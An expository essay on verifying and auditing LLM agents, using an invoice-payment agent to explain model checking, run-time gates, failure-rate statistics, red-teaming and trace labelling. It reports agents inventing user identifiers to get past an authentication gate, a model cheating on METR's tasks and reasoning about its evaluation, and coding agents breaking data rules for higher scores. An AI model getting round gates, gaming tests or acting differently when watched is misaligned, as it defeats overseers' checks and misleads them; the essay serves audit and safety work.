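Here e is an outside tool or agent, and VM(e) means that e has passed the system's validation. If the invoice agent could hand bank-detail checks to an outside agent, this property would stop it from using one that had not passed validation. The framework assumes that the validation works. If validation only checked that the outside agent had a web address, the property would still hold, but the invoice agent could hand the checks to an unsafe agent.

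A safety property of the lifecycle is:

AG( state = COMPLETED → previous state = IN PROGRESS )

A sub-task can't count as finished unless it was under way just before. Checking this rule would catch a system that marks an invoice as paid without starting the payment, but not one that pays the wrong amount.

Allegrini and colleagues specify these properties but don't prove that any system satisfies them. They report no model-checking run and leave deriving models from real code to future work. That matters because properties that seem sensible individually can contradict each other, as these do. Suppose the agent can't pay until it has looked up the purchase order, and the look-up fails permanently. One property lets a sub-task start only after everything it depends on has succeeded, so the payment can never start. Another requires every sub-task in the plan to start eventually. A system whose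 look-ups can fail permanently therefore can't satisfy both. The clerk may also get no answer, because a third property lets the host agent reply only after every sub-task has started. Once noticed, the problem is easy to fix by adding an exception for sub-tasks whose prerequisites have failed.

### How a model checker works

A model checker takes a formula and a finite model of a system, and determines whether every run of the model satisfies the formula. To build the model, the auditor lists the facts that can vary and the steps that can change them.

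A very small model of one invoice could have three such facts: whether the documents agree, the agent's stored result from comparing them ("none", "yes" or "no"), and whether the invoice is open, paid or flagged. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible states. The agent can compare the documents and store the result, pay the invoice if the stored result is "yes", or flag it if the result is "no". The supplier can replace the invoice with a corrected version at any time before payment.

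The checker starts from the initial states, follows every permitted step, records each state it hasn't met before, and stops when there are no new ones. Each time a payment occurs, it tests whether the documents agree. In this model it would return a run like the following:

1. Invoice 5120 arrives for €8,000, and the documents agree.
2. The agent compares them and stores "yes".
3. The supplier replaces the file with a version for €9,500.
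4. The agent reads its stored result and pays €9,500.

Such a run is called a counterexample. A tester would have found it only by thinking to replace a file between the comparison and the payment. The developer can fix the fault by repeating the comparison at the moment of payment and locking the documents until the payment is done. The auditor then runs the check again, and if no counterexample remains, the property holds for every run of the model, however long. For a liveness property, the checker looks for a loop, such as one in which an agent asks the warehouse for a missing receipt, gets no reply and asks again forever.

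Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so adding 30 of them to the 18-state model gives about 19 billion. Many tools handle this by describing huge sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing them. A more basic limitation is that the proof applies only to the model. If the auditor forgets to include in the model that suppliers can replace files, the checker will report that the faulty agent is fine.

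### Checking decisions separately from the world

Nobody can write a complete model of the world an agent acts in, so Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, prove only that an agent makes the right decisions given what it believes. They leave the accuracy of its beliefs to other methods.

The agents in their work are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in a store, and B p means that the store contains p. The method has four steps:

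1. Model how the decision-making agent behaves and what goes in and out of it.
2. Model-check the agent while its inputs vary without restriction.
3. Add facts about the environment, established separately, to derive properties of the whole system.
4. Revise the first step if the agent changes, and the third if knowledge of the environment improves.

In the second step, their tool explores every execution of the agent's actual program, which removes the risk that a hand-built model differs from the code. One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after a disaster. The tool tries both the case in which the sensors report a survivor and the case in which they don't, and it proves:

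G( B can_leave → ( B found ∨ B area_empty ) )

If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. That belief could still be wrong if someone is buried under rubble. If engineers can separately show that the sensors are accurate, they can draw the stronger conclusion that either the robot finds the person or the area really is empty.

Another example is a satellite that has to stay on a set path. No one can prove that it always will, because a broken fuel line could knock it off. Fisher, Dennis and Webster instead proved that when the satellite detects it is off the path, it forms an intention to return. Some proof attempts failed and revealed bugs. One bug occurred when a request to change position arrived in the middle of a correction, and the satellite could then try to go to two places at once.

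For the invoice agent, the corresponding property is:

G( pay(i) → B match(i) )

The agent that paid €9,500 for invoice 5120 satisfies this formula, because its stored result was "yes". The payment rule was therefore fine, and the developer needs to fix how the agent keeps its information up to date. Regulators may care about this difference too. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it calculates that speeding is the best way to avoid a crash.

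The exact wording of a belief property matters a lot. The general aim in the 2013 paper is that an agent never chooses an option it believes is unsafe. On its own, this would let an agent pass without checking anything, because it would then have no beliefs about danger. The invoice formula avoids this by requiring a positive belief that the documents match. One of the aviation rules that Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified has the same stricter form, letting an unmanned aircraft taxi only if it believes it has clearance.

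### Counterexamples as explanations

The four-step run for invoice 5120 shows how the agent can fail, so an engineer who reads it can see which step to change. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) uses counterexamples for this purpose. In its case study, two teams search a disaster area with three drones. The model contains eleven agents: the drones, their human commanders, two planning programs and the environment.

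In one scenario, a drone fails and has to crash either into a hangar that holds the team's critical equipment or into a public car park. It must ask a commander before choosing the hangar, and if the commander refuses, it has to use the car park. The model checker reported a violation of the formula about the commander's authorisation and produced a graph of the run, in which the agents' actions link each state to the next. An engineer could see from the graph that the drone wasn't allowed to crash into the hangar because the commander had refused. The study therefore treats a violation as a judgement on an action as well as a possible sign of a design error.

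The checker handled 31 formulae and about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states in 9.5 seconds, so a model of this kind can be fairly detailed. It is less certain whether the explanations help, because the study didn't test them with users. They are also written for engineers, and someone like a finance clerk would get little from a state graph. The study suggests that answers in ordinary language would serve non-engineers better.

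A counterexample shows one way the model can fail, which may differ from what happened in a particular case. To explain a real payment, the auditor has to find the same steps in the trace. If the trace for invoice 5120 shows that the supplier never replaced the file, the wrong payment had another cause.

### Reactions, rules and principles

This kind of proof suits some of an agent's decisions better than others. Fisher and colleagues propose a three-layer framework so that a certifying body can ask for different evidence about each layer.

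The reactions layer covers quick automatic responses, such as the invoice agent trying again when a database query times out. Engineers can analyse and test these responses much as they would those of any other control system. Model checking is most useful in the rules layer, where the agent applies explicit rules such as three-way matching. The principles layer is for situations that the rules don't settle. For example, a small supplier might ask for early payment because it can't otherwise pay its staff, and the manufacturer may have no policy on such requests.

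A proof about the principles layer would need an agreed account of what a good decision is, a question Fisher and colleagues leave out of their article's scope. Even the rules layer takes human work. Fisher and colleagues note that no one could automatically turn written standards into specifications for a checking tool, and that most standards said little about autonomy or uncertainty.

### When a language model makes the decision

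The methods described so far assume a decision step that a model checker can explore. Fisher, Dennis and Webster chose agents with explicit beliefs and plans partly because the reasons for a neural network's actions are often opaque. A language model is a neural network whose weights don't divide neatly into beliefs and plans, and almost any change in the text it reads could change what it does next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a supplier's 200-word note could take about 10⁹⁴⁰ forms. The drone study could handle 10³⁸ states because its model had a simple structure that the tool could exploit. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model treats every possible note. Tests can bound how often the language model goes wrong, but they can't show that it never does.

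The 2013 method can still help if the auditor changes which part of the system is verified. Fisher, Dennis and Webster let the agent's inputs vary without restriction and proved properties of its decisions. An auditor can also leave the language model unrestricted, assuming that it may propose any action at any time, and prove properties of the ordinary software around it.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes several systems of this sort. AgentVerify treats the language model as an unpredictable component inside a finite-state machine. AgentProof examines the fixed workflow that connects models, tools and approvals before it runs. Of 18 workflows, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent failed a policy that required a human approval step. The check takes less than a second for workflows with up to 5,000 nodes. An auditor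 could find such mistakes without running the language model, so this is an easy place to start. But the check works only for workflows fixed in advance, and many agents decide their next step as they go.

### Proving the gate

Run-time enforcement is the main approach for agents that make up their plans as they go. A separate program, which I'll call a gate, checks each proposed action and blocks violations before they take effect.

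Suppose the language model proposes to pay invoice 5120. The gate intercepts the call, looks up the order, receipt, current invoice and confirmed bank account itself, and evaluates match(5120). If the result is true, the gate passes the call to the payment service. Otherwise it blocks the payment, records the attempt and sends the invoice to a clerk.

The auditor can now argue that G( pay(i) → match(i) ) holds, on four conditions:

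- Every payment has to go through the gate, so the agent has no other route to the bank.
- The gate's code implements the rule correctly.
- The agent can't change the gate or the rule.
- The records that the gate reads are true and don't change before the payment is complete.

The gate may be only a few hundred lines of ordinary code, so model checking or a conventional proof is realistic for the second condition. The first and third depend on permissions, which the auditor can inspect. The argument does not depend on how the language model behaves, so the proof remains valid if the model or prompt changes, or if a supplier's note manipulates the agent, as long as the four conditions still hold.

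Proving a property of the gate does not change how the model behaves. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) counts unsafe proposals separately from violations that take effect, because a gate can block every violation its rules can express while the model keeps proposing them. Auditors should ask for both numbers. If the invoice agent proposes 300 unmatched payments a month and the gate stops all of them, the property holds, but the company is relying entirely on the gate to prevent those payments.

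Gates also can't guarantee liveness, because blocking an action never makes another one happen. To make sure the agent deals with every invoice, the manufacturer needs another mechanism, such as a timer that sends any untouched invoice to a clerk after five days.

An auditor can test a gate on old records before it blocks any real actions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a deterministic check that makes the same decisions on a completed trace as it would have made during the run. This works only if the records include the data the gate would have read. With a year of invoices with known outcomes, the auditor could count the bad payments the gate would have stopped and the good ones it would have held up.

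### What enforcement achieves in practice

Results from 2025 and 2026 are good for narrow rules and much weaker for whole tasks. Of the systems in the table, AgentSpec checks rules before each action. Agent-C works while the language model is writing a tool call, blocking any continuation that would break a rule about the order of actions, so the model writes a permitted call instead. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses records of earlier runs to estimate the chance that the current one will lead to a violation, and intervenes early. The generic rules come from a test on recorded runs, which *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites. TRIAD-SAFETY blocks unsafe actions in simulated customer-service tasks.

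| System | Effect on violations | Effect on useful work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions by coding agents | Added milliseconds per rule | Dantas and colleagues |
| Agent-C | Raised compliance to 100 percent, from 83.7 with GPT-5 and 77.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5's task utility rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent | Dantas and colleagues |
| ProbGuard | Cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent in household tasks; the rate without monitoring was 40.63 percent | Added milliseconds; used 12.05 percent fewer tokens | Dantas and colleagues; *ProbGuard* |
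| Generic monitoring rules | Flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks on one benchmark | Also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs | *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* |
| TRIAD-SAFETY | Blocked up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions | In most settings, agents completed under 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly | Dantas and colleagues |

False blocks could easily cancel out the benefit of the agent. If a gate wrongly stopped 29.3 percent of the manufacturer's 10,000 monthly invoices, clerks would have 2,930 extra cases, or about 98 hours of work at two minutes each. Rules written for invoices should do much better than generic ones, but the auditor has to measure this. *VIGIL* (2026) has a suitable test design, which uses real agent runs already labeled for whether a violation occurred and counts any alarm on a harmless run as a false positive.

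The TRIAD-SAFETY result is the most worrying in the table. When the gate blocked an action, agents often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check. The gate blocked those attempts too, and the agents kept trying others and made no progress on their tasks. Researchers call this loss of useful work the verifier tax. The experiment used two fairly small open-weight models, so stronger agents might do better, though they might also be better at getting around the gate.

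Other studies have found that enforcement can help an agent finish its work. Agent-C raised task utility, as the table shows. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that a gate raised task success, because it blocked actions that would have silently corrupted records and made the tasks impossible to complete. A likely reason the results differ across studies is that the agents had different options after a block. Agent-C steers the model to a permitted action, while an agent that only gets a refusal has to improvise. The invoice agent can always flag an invoice, so with a strict gate, extra work for clerks would probably be a bigger problem for the manufacturer than stuck tasks.

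None of these figures is very reliable yet. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to both the verifier tax and the reports of 100 percent compliance, so further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers. They also found no study that measured how much enforcement slows down a whole task.

### What remains unproved

A gate enforces whatever rule it has, including a mistaken one. Suppose the manufacturer wants to prevent double payments and the software firm writes:

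G( pay(n) → X G ¬pay(n) )

Here ¬ means "not" and n is an invoice number, so the formula means that once the agent has paid an invoice, it never pays one with the same number again. The agent that paid invoices 4471 and 4471-A for the same delivery satisfies this formula. The rule should have been about deliveries, and a correct proof that the agent satisfies the formula would have hidden the double payment.

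Language models can draft such formulas, but the drafts need careful checking. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The syntax was valid 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of the translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better, but valid syntax is still poor evidence that a rule is right. Finance staff could have spotted the mistake from 4471-A alone, so a better check is to show them concrete runs that the formula allows and forbids, and ask whether they agree.

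A correct rule can still fail if the gate has wrong information. The gate checks the company's records, not the goods themselves, so a forged delivery note may make match(i) true when nothing has arrived. Records can also change between the check and the payment, as with invoice 5120. Blocking every payment whose records have changed would be too strict, because the change might only be a corrected shelf number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measures how often guards against outdated readings block harmless actions. For invoices, rechecking the fields that the rule uses and locking them during payment should be enough.

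The gate also shouldn't trust facts that the agent supplies. If the agent's call includes a bank account number, the gate should look up the confirmed account and compare the two. Of seven verification and enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only Agent-C addressed whether credentials were genuine, and it did so only partly.

In the hardest cases, every step is allowed. Suppose a fraudster, posing as a supplier, emails the manufacturer a new telephone number, and the agent updates the supplier's record. A week later, the fraudster sends new bank details. An employee rings the number on file to confirm them, the fraudster answers, and the employee approves the account. The agent then pays a genuine invoice for goods that arrived, so match(i) is true even though the money goes to the fraudster.

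The manufacturer could add a rule against confirming bank details through a telephone number that changed in the past 30 days, but only if someone has thought of this fraud first. According to Dantas and colleagues, run-time guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and existing verified systems handle between 5 and 30 actions. This fraud takes more than a week, during which the agent processes thousands of other invoices. If one agent updates the supplier records and another makes the payments, a gate that checks only one of them won't cover the whole sequence.

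## Testing behaviour and reading traces

A proof about the gate covers only rules that ordinary software can check. Suppose a supplier bills one delivery twice, describing the goods as "M8 hex bolts, zinc" in June and "fasteners per order 771" in July. The warehouse often records a delivery in several parts, so a program can't simply close a receipt after the first payment. The language model has to decide whether the two invoices are for the same goods, and nobody can prove that it will always be right. The auditor can still run the agent many times, label each trace as a violation or not, and estimate how often violations occur.

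### Choosing scenarios and repeating runs

A scenario contains everything the agent would meet on a real job, including the invoice, the orders and receipts, earlier payments and the agent's stored notes. The auditor decides the correct outcome in advance. To estimate how often the agent fails in normal use, the auditor draws scenarios at random from real invoices. Deliberately hard cases help find faults, but the auditor should report their results separately, because a test made mostly of such cases will give a much higher failure rate than the manufacturer will see.

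One run of each scenario isn't enough. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 software tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 should make a model choose its most likely next word every time, but scores still varied at that setting because the hardware and software that serve the model introduce small differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

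One of those agents solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9 percent at least once, but only 15.5 percent all five times. The 52.9 percent matters to someone who can keep the best attempt. An auditor checking a critical property needs the equivalent of the 15.5 percent, because the manufacturer can't undo a double payment by running the invoice again.

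### What a clean record shows

Suppose the agent violates the property with an unknown probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how large p could plausibly be, the auditor looks for the value at which a clean record would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5 percent, so the auditor can report 3/n as an upper limit with 95 percent confidence.

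Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 5 percent.

For the invoice agent, 300 clean runs put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At 10,000 invoices a month, the agent could still be making as many as 100 bad payments. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or one bad payment a month, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean runs, which is three months' worth of invoices. Accepting less confidence doesn't reduce the number of runs much. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula at 90 percent confidence, where a 5 percent limit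 takes about 45 clean runs, compared with 59 at 95 percent.

A single violation among the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent, and the auditor would need 473 runs in total, with no further violation, to bring it back to 1 percent. The violation would also disprove the property, which may matter more to the manufacturer than the exact rate.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to eight public test suites for language models. Seven had the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1 percent rate of harmful output, but none had the 2,995 needed to rule out a 0.1 percent rate. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would get through one widely cited suite of 520 prompts without a failure 59.4 percent of the time. Kaur concludes that these tests are informative about common harms but far too small for rare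 ones, and wants developers to publish the upper limit on the rate of harmful output instead of reporting only that they saw none.

The auditor can learn more from 300 runs by using them on cases where the property could fail. Only a repeated bill can cause a double payment. If 2 percent of invoices are repeated bills, a random sample of 300 invoices contains about six. If the auditor instead draws 300 repeated bills at random and the agent handles them all correctly, the upper limit on double payments is 1 percent of the 200 repeated bills in a month, or two a month. This works only if the auditor knows how common repeated bills are and can recognise them in old records, including those nobody noticed at the time.

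### When the limit is wrong

The formula treats the runs as independent samples of the agent's future work. Suppose the auditor makes 300 runs out of only 12 invoices, using each one 25 times. Runs on the same invoice tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than runs on 300 different invoices. A standard correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 runs are then worth about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 to roughly 3.4 percent. Kaur regards this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

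Changing the agent during testing causes a simpler problem. If the software firm edits the prompt after run 200, the auditor has 200 runs of one agent and 100 of another, with limits of about 1.5 and 3 percent. Only the 3 percent limit applies to the agent that will pay suppliers.

The test inputs may also differ from the real ones. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This difference may not matter for prompts meant to imitate attacks, but no public collection of real attacks is large enough to check. Finding no failures on one mix of inputs doesn't limit how often the agent could fail on another, unless there is reason to think the agent treats them alike.

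Random tests can understate the risk from attackers, who choose their inputs. If one wording in 100,000 makes the agent pay a false invoice, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who has found that wording will use it every time. Red-team exercises are better suited to this threat, but their trials are easy to miscount. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred attempts as one trial when the expert learns from each attempt.

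A red team's failure to break an agent is good evidence of safety only if the team would probably have broken a vulnerable one. Suppose a team breaks 90 percent of vulnerable agents and 10 percent of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable agent as against a vulnerable one. If it instead breaks 85 percent of acceptable agents, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail. An auditor can estimate the success rate against vulnerable agents by having the team attack a copy of the agent with a known weakness. Kaur notes that developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

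An attacker can also try again. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests that divide a dangerous task into steps and start an agent at each one. How much a clean record proves depends on what a failed attempt costs the attacker. Let a task have k steps, each with success probability p, and let the attacker have B attempts, where each attempt is a try at one step. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of completing the task is at most

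(B − k + 1) × pᵏ

If the attacker keeps all progress, it is at most

C(B, k) × pᵏ

where C(B, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B. With four steps, a 5 percent chance at each and 20 attempts, the limits are about 0.01 percent and 3 percent.

The difference is just as large when the auditor has only test results. Ten failed tests at each of four steps show, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the chance of completing the task is at most 1 in 100. That limit holds for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if they erase none. In the fraud with the changed telephone number, the false number stays in the supplier's record even if the manufacturer rejects the new bank details, so the fraudster can try again from there. Restoring the old number after every rejected change would make the fraud harder and the auditor's tests more informative.

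These results assume that no step is easier in a real attack than in the tests, whatever happened in the earlier steps. The tests don't check this assumption, and it could easily be false. Suppose two steps always succeed when a temporary employee is answering the telephone, which is 10 percent of the time, and only then. An auditor who tests the steps separately would multiply the two success rates and get 1 percent, but a fraudster who rings while that employee is answering will get through both.

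### Who labels the traces

In a large test, a person or an automated check has to decide which of several thousand traces contain a violation. The cheapest option is a rule, meaning a short program, which could search the payment log for two payments against the same delivery number. It would give the same answer every time, but it would miss a repeated bill with a different delivery number and may also flag harmless runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, used two automatic checks to find coding agents that had broken a task's rules about data. They then read every hit and cleared seven, four of them because the checks had traced the data incorrectly. Reading the hits removes false alarms, but it can't find violations that the checks missed.

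A language model used as a judge can apply criteria that are hard to program, such as whether two descriptions refer to the same goods. The auditor gives it a written list of yes-or-no questions and asks it to quote the passage of the trace that supports each answer. It is sensible to hide the result of the run from the judge, as Chaduvula and colleagues did, because a judge that has been told a payment was wrong may be more likely to find fault with the steps that led to it. A judge built on the same model as the agent may make the same errors.

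Human labellers are slower than automated ones and often disagree, but a person has to decide what counts as a violation. The auditor can have two people label the same sample independently. If they often disagree, the definition probably needs revising before anyone automates the labelling.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 1 percent of the month's 10,000 runs violate a property. A detector flags 90 percent of the violations and also flags 5 percent of the good runs. It sounds accurate, but most of its flags are wrong:

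| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15 percent, are real. There are 99 times as many good runs as violations, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more flags than the violations do. In general, the share of flags that are real is

sv / (sv + f(1 − v))

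where v is the violation rate, s is the share of violations the detector catches (its sensitivity) and f is its false-alarm rate. Catching every violation would raise the share only to 17 percent. Cutting false alarms from 5 to 0.5 percent would raise it to 65 percent, so for rare violations an auditor should usually work on the false alarms first.

An auditor who reported the flag rate as the violation rate would say 5.85 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. Reading all 585 flagged traces would correct this and take about 20 hours at two minutes each. The ten missed violations are much harder to find. If the auditor reads 300 of the 9,415 unflagged traces and finds nothing wrong, the violation rate among the unflagged traces could still be up to about 1 percent by the rule of three, or 94 missed violations. The report should therefore give the number of confirmed violations and a separate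 upper limit on the number the detector may have missed.

### An audit of behavioural detectors

The 90 and 5 percent in this example would have to come from measuring the detector. In October, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) measured their own detectors in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They gave agents arithmetic word problems and a calculator, and corrupted each calculator result with 15 percent probability, usually by changing it by 1 or 2 or swapping two digits. They prompted the agents to use the calculator without warning them that it might be wrong. Because the team knew the true result, the corrupted result and the value the agent used next, they could check each automatic label against the trace.

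The team started with 30 problems and six models, then ran eight models on 500 problems twice, for up to 1,000 traces per model. A program checked the final answer. Another looked for verification, which it defined as repeating an earlier calculation. A third traced whether the wrong value reached later steps or the answer. Each could follow its rule exactly and still give a misleading description of the run:

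| Event in the trace | Automatic label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator returns 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continues with 6 without another call | Not verified | The agent corrected the error |
| An agent stuck in a loop repeats a calculation | Verified | The agent checked nothing |
| The agent explains why a result is wrong but doesn't recalculate | Not verified | The agent noticed the error |
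| The agent states the right answer but omits the required answer line | Unanswered | The agent solved the problem |
| The server can't read the agent's tool call, and the run stops | Wrong, if a program scores only final answers | The server failed |

Adeniji and colleagues call the behaviour in the first row a silent override. Its share of the corrupted results whose effect they could trace ranged from 10 percent for Nemotron 3 Ultra to 85 percent for Mistral Large 3. A reader who saw only the verification label would think Mistral Large 3 almost never dealt with a calculator error, when it usually did.

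One of the researchers reviewed 90 of the early traces. The automatic verification label matched the human label in 67 of 81 comparable cases, or 83 percent. Labelling every trace "not verified" would have scored 93 percent, because the reviewer found no verification in 75 of the 81. The detector labelled 16 traces as verified, and the reviewer agreed with only four. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewer chose the traces and could see the automatic labels, so these figures don't estimate the error rate across all runs.

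Two further people then labelled 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any earlier labels. Their kappa with each other on verification was also 0.29. The question "did the agent verify the result?" seems too vague, and a better program alone wouldn't fix that. An auditor would get more consistent labels by asking whether the agent repeated the calculation and, separately, whether it used the wrong value.

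A chemistry task showed that results for one tool or task may not carry over to another. Five models had to look up the energies of molecules and calculate with them, and the experiment corrupted both the lookups and the calculator. Agents used the wrong retrieved value in 681 of the 702 cases where the team could tell, and repeated only 2 of 718 corrupted lookups. With the same calculator, three of the models had repeated 41 to 70 percent of the corrupted calculations on arithmetic, but no model repeated any on chemistry. The numbers and the size of the errors differed between the tasks, so Adeniji and colleagues claim only the direction of this effect. A likely explanation is that the agents could redo the easy sums themselves but had nothing to compare a molecule's energy with.

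Similarly, the invoice agent can add up the lines of an invoice and detect a wrong total, but it cannot work out how many boxes arrived at the warehouse. An auditor who tests it only with wrong totals may conclude that it checks its tools' outputs carefully, and never find out that it accepts any goods receipt.

The measurement method affected the results in other ways. Improving the detector that traced wrong values reduced one model's undecidable cases from 56 to 6 out of 155 on the same traces. The model gpt-oss-20b scored 52 percent on the uncorrupted chemistry questions when server failures counted as wrong answers, and 97 percent when the team excluded them. Each call had its own chance of corruption, so agents that got stuck in loops also met more errors. For Nemotron, comparing runs with and without an error gave an accuracy gap of about 26 points, but comparing them by whether the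 first call was corrupted, which was random, gave a gap of 8.4 points.

Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each label with its evidence and any human correction, and noting whether the question applied to that run and whether something cut the run short. This takes an auditor little effort and lets a reader challenge a label without repeating the whole test. The study examined only one team's own rules, so it doesn't show how common these faults are elsewhere.

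### When the agent games or recognises the test

An accurate label still doesn't help if the agent's behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. An agent can get a good score without doing the task, or it can recognise the test and act differently.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

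| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of others in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's text.

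Cheating can distort comparisons even when it is rare. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked three coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each agent 52 times on each of two models. Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. The auditor should check for violations before comparing scores, and publish the results with and without the rejected runs.

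A more basic problem for inference is that the agent may recognise the test. Let p(test) be the violation rate during tests and p(work) the rate in real use. A record of n runs without a violation gives an upper limit for p(test). If the agent can't tell tests from real use, the same limit applies to p(work). If it can, p(work) could be anything, and another 30,000 test runs would only make the estimate of p(test) more precise. METR noted that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This makes it less safe to assume that the limit for p(test) also applies to p(work), though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse in real use.

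METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour and successful concealment would look the same in the test results, and METR thinks traditional testing before release can't tell them apart without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

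Records of real work can provide part of the missing evidence. During a trial period in which a clerk approves every payment, the auditor could draw 300 of the invoice agent's real decisions at random and compare them with the bank and warehouse records. A much higher violation rate than in the tests would show that the tests were unrepresentative, whatever the cause. A similar rate would be reassuring only about fairly common violations, because 300 decisions without a violation are still compatible with a rate of up to 1 percent. The agent might also behave differently once the clerk no longer checks its payments. For both reasons, the manufacturer still needs the gate for payments that would be very damaging.

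### Sharing the work with AI agents

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to invent scenarios, label traces and draft reports. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested how using these agents changes the work. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming, to find failures in a shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents: one suggested attacks, one flagged possible failures in the conversation, and one drafted the report. About half the students worked alone first.

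With help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and each tried 3.3 kinds of attack on average instead of 2.5. Attacks that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often in the assisted session, 12.9 percent of the time compared with 4.4 percent when they worked alone. Some students said the suggestions gave them ideas, while others found themselves copying the same style.

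The students decided which attacks had succeeded, and in the assisted session they saw an AI agent's assessment first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from students judging the same answers more harshly. They rated 43 percent of answers as high or critical severity in the assisted session and 14 percent in the unassisted one. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which session each came from.

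The students didn't check the AI agents' work very thoroughly. The detector flagged 275 of 310 answers, and for 264 of those the student recorded the same type of failure. Yet the students counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, so at least four in five flags were for attacks they didn't count as successes. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. One student admitted not spending "much time actually thinking about it" when working with AI. Giving a person the final decision is a weak safeguard if that person accepts nearly everything, and a professional auditor with 585 flags to read may be just as tempted to do so.

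Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for e-commerce. The interviewees wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair to check whether the repair had worked. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents by asking whether the suggested attacks were up to date, whether they were too similar, and why the agent had proposed them. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Four interviews can't show how widespread this view is, but the reasoning is sound. If the number of failures falls after an update, the system may have improved, or somebody may have changed the detector. Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording the versions of the auditing agents and evaluating them periodically.

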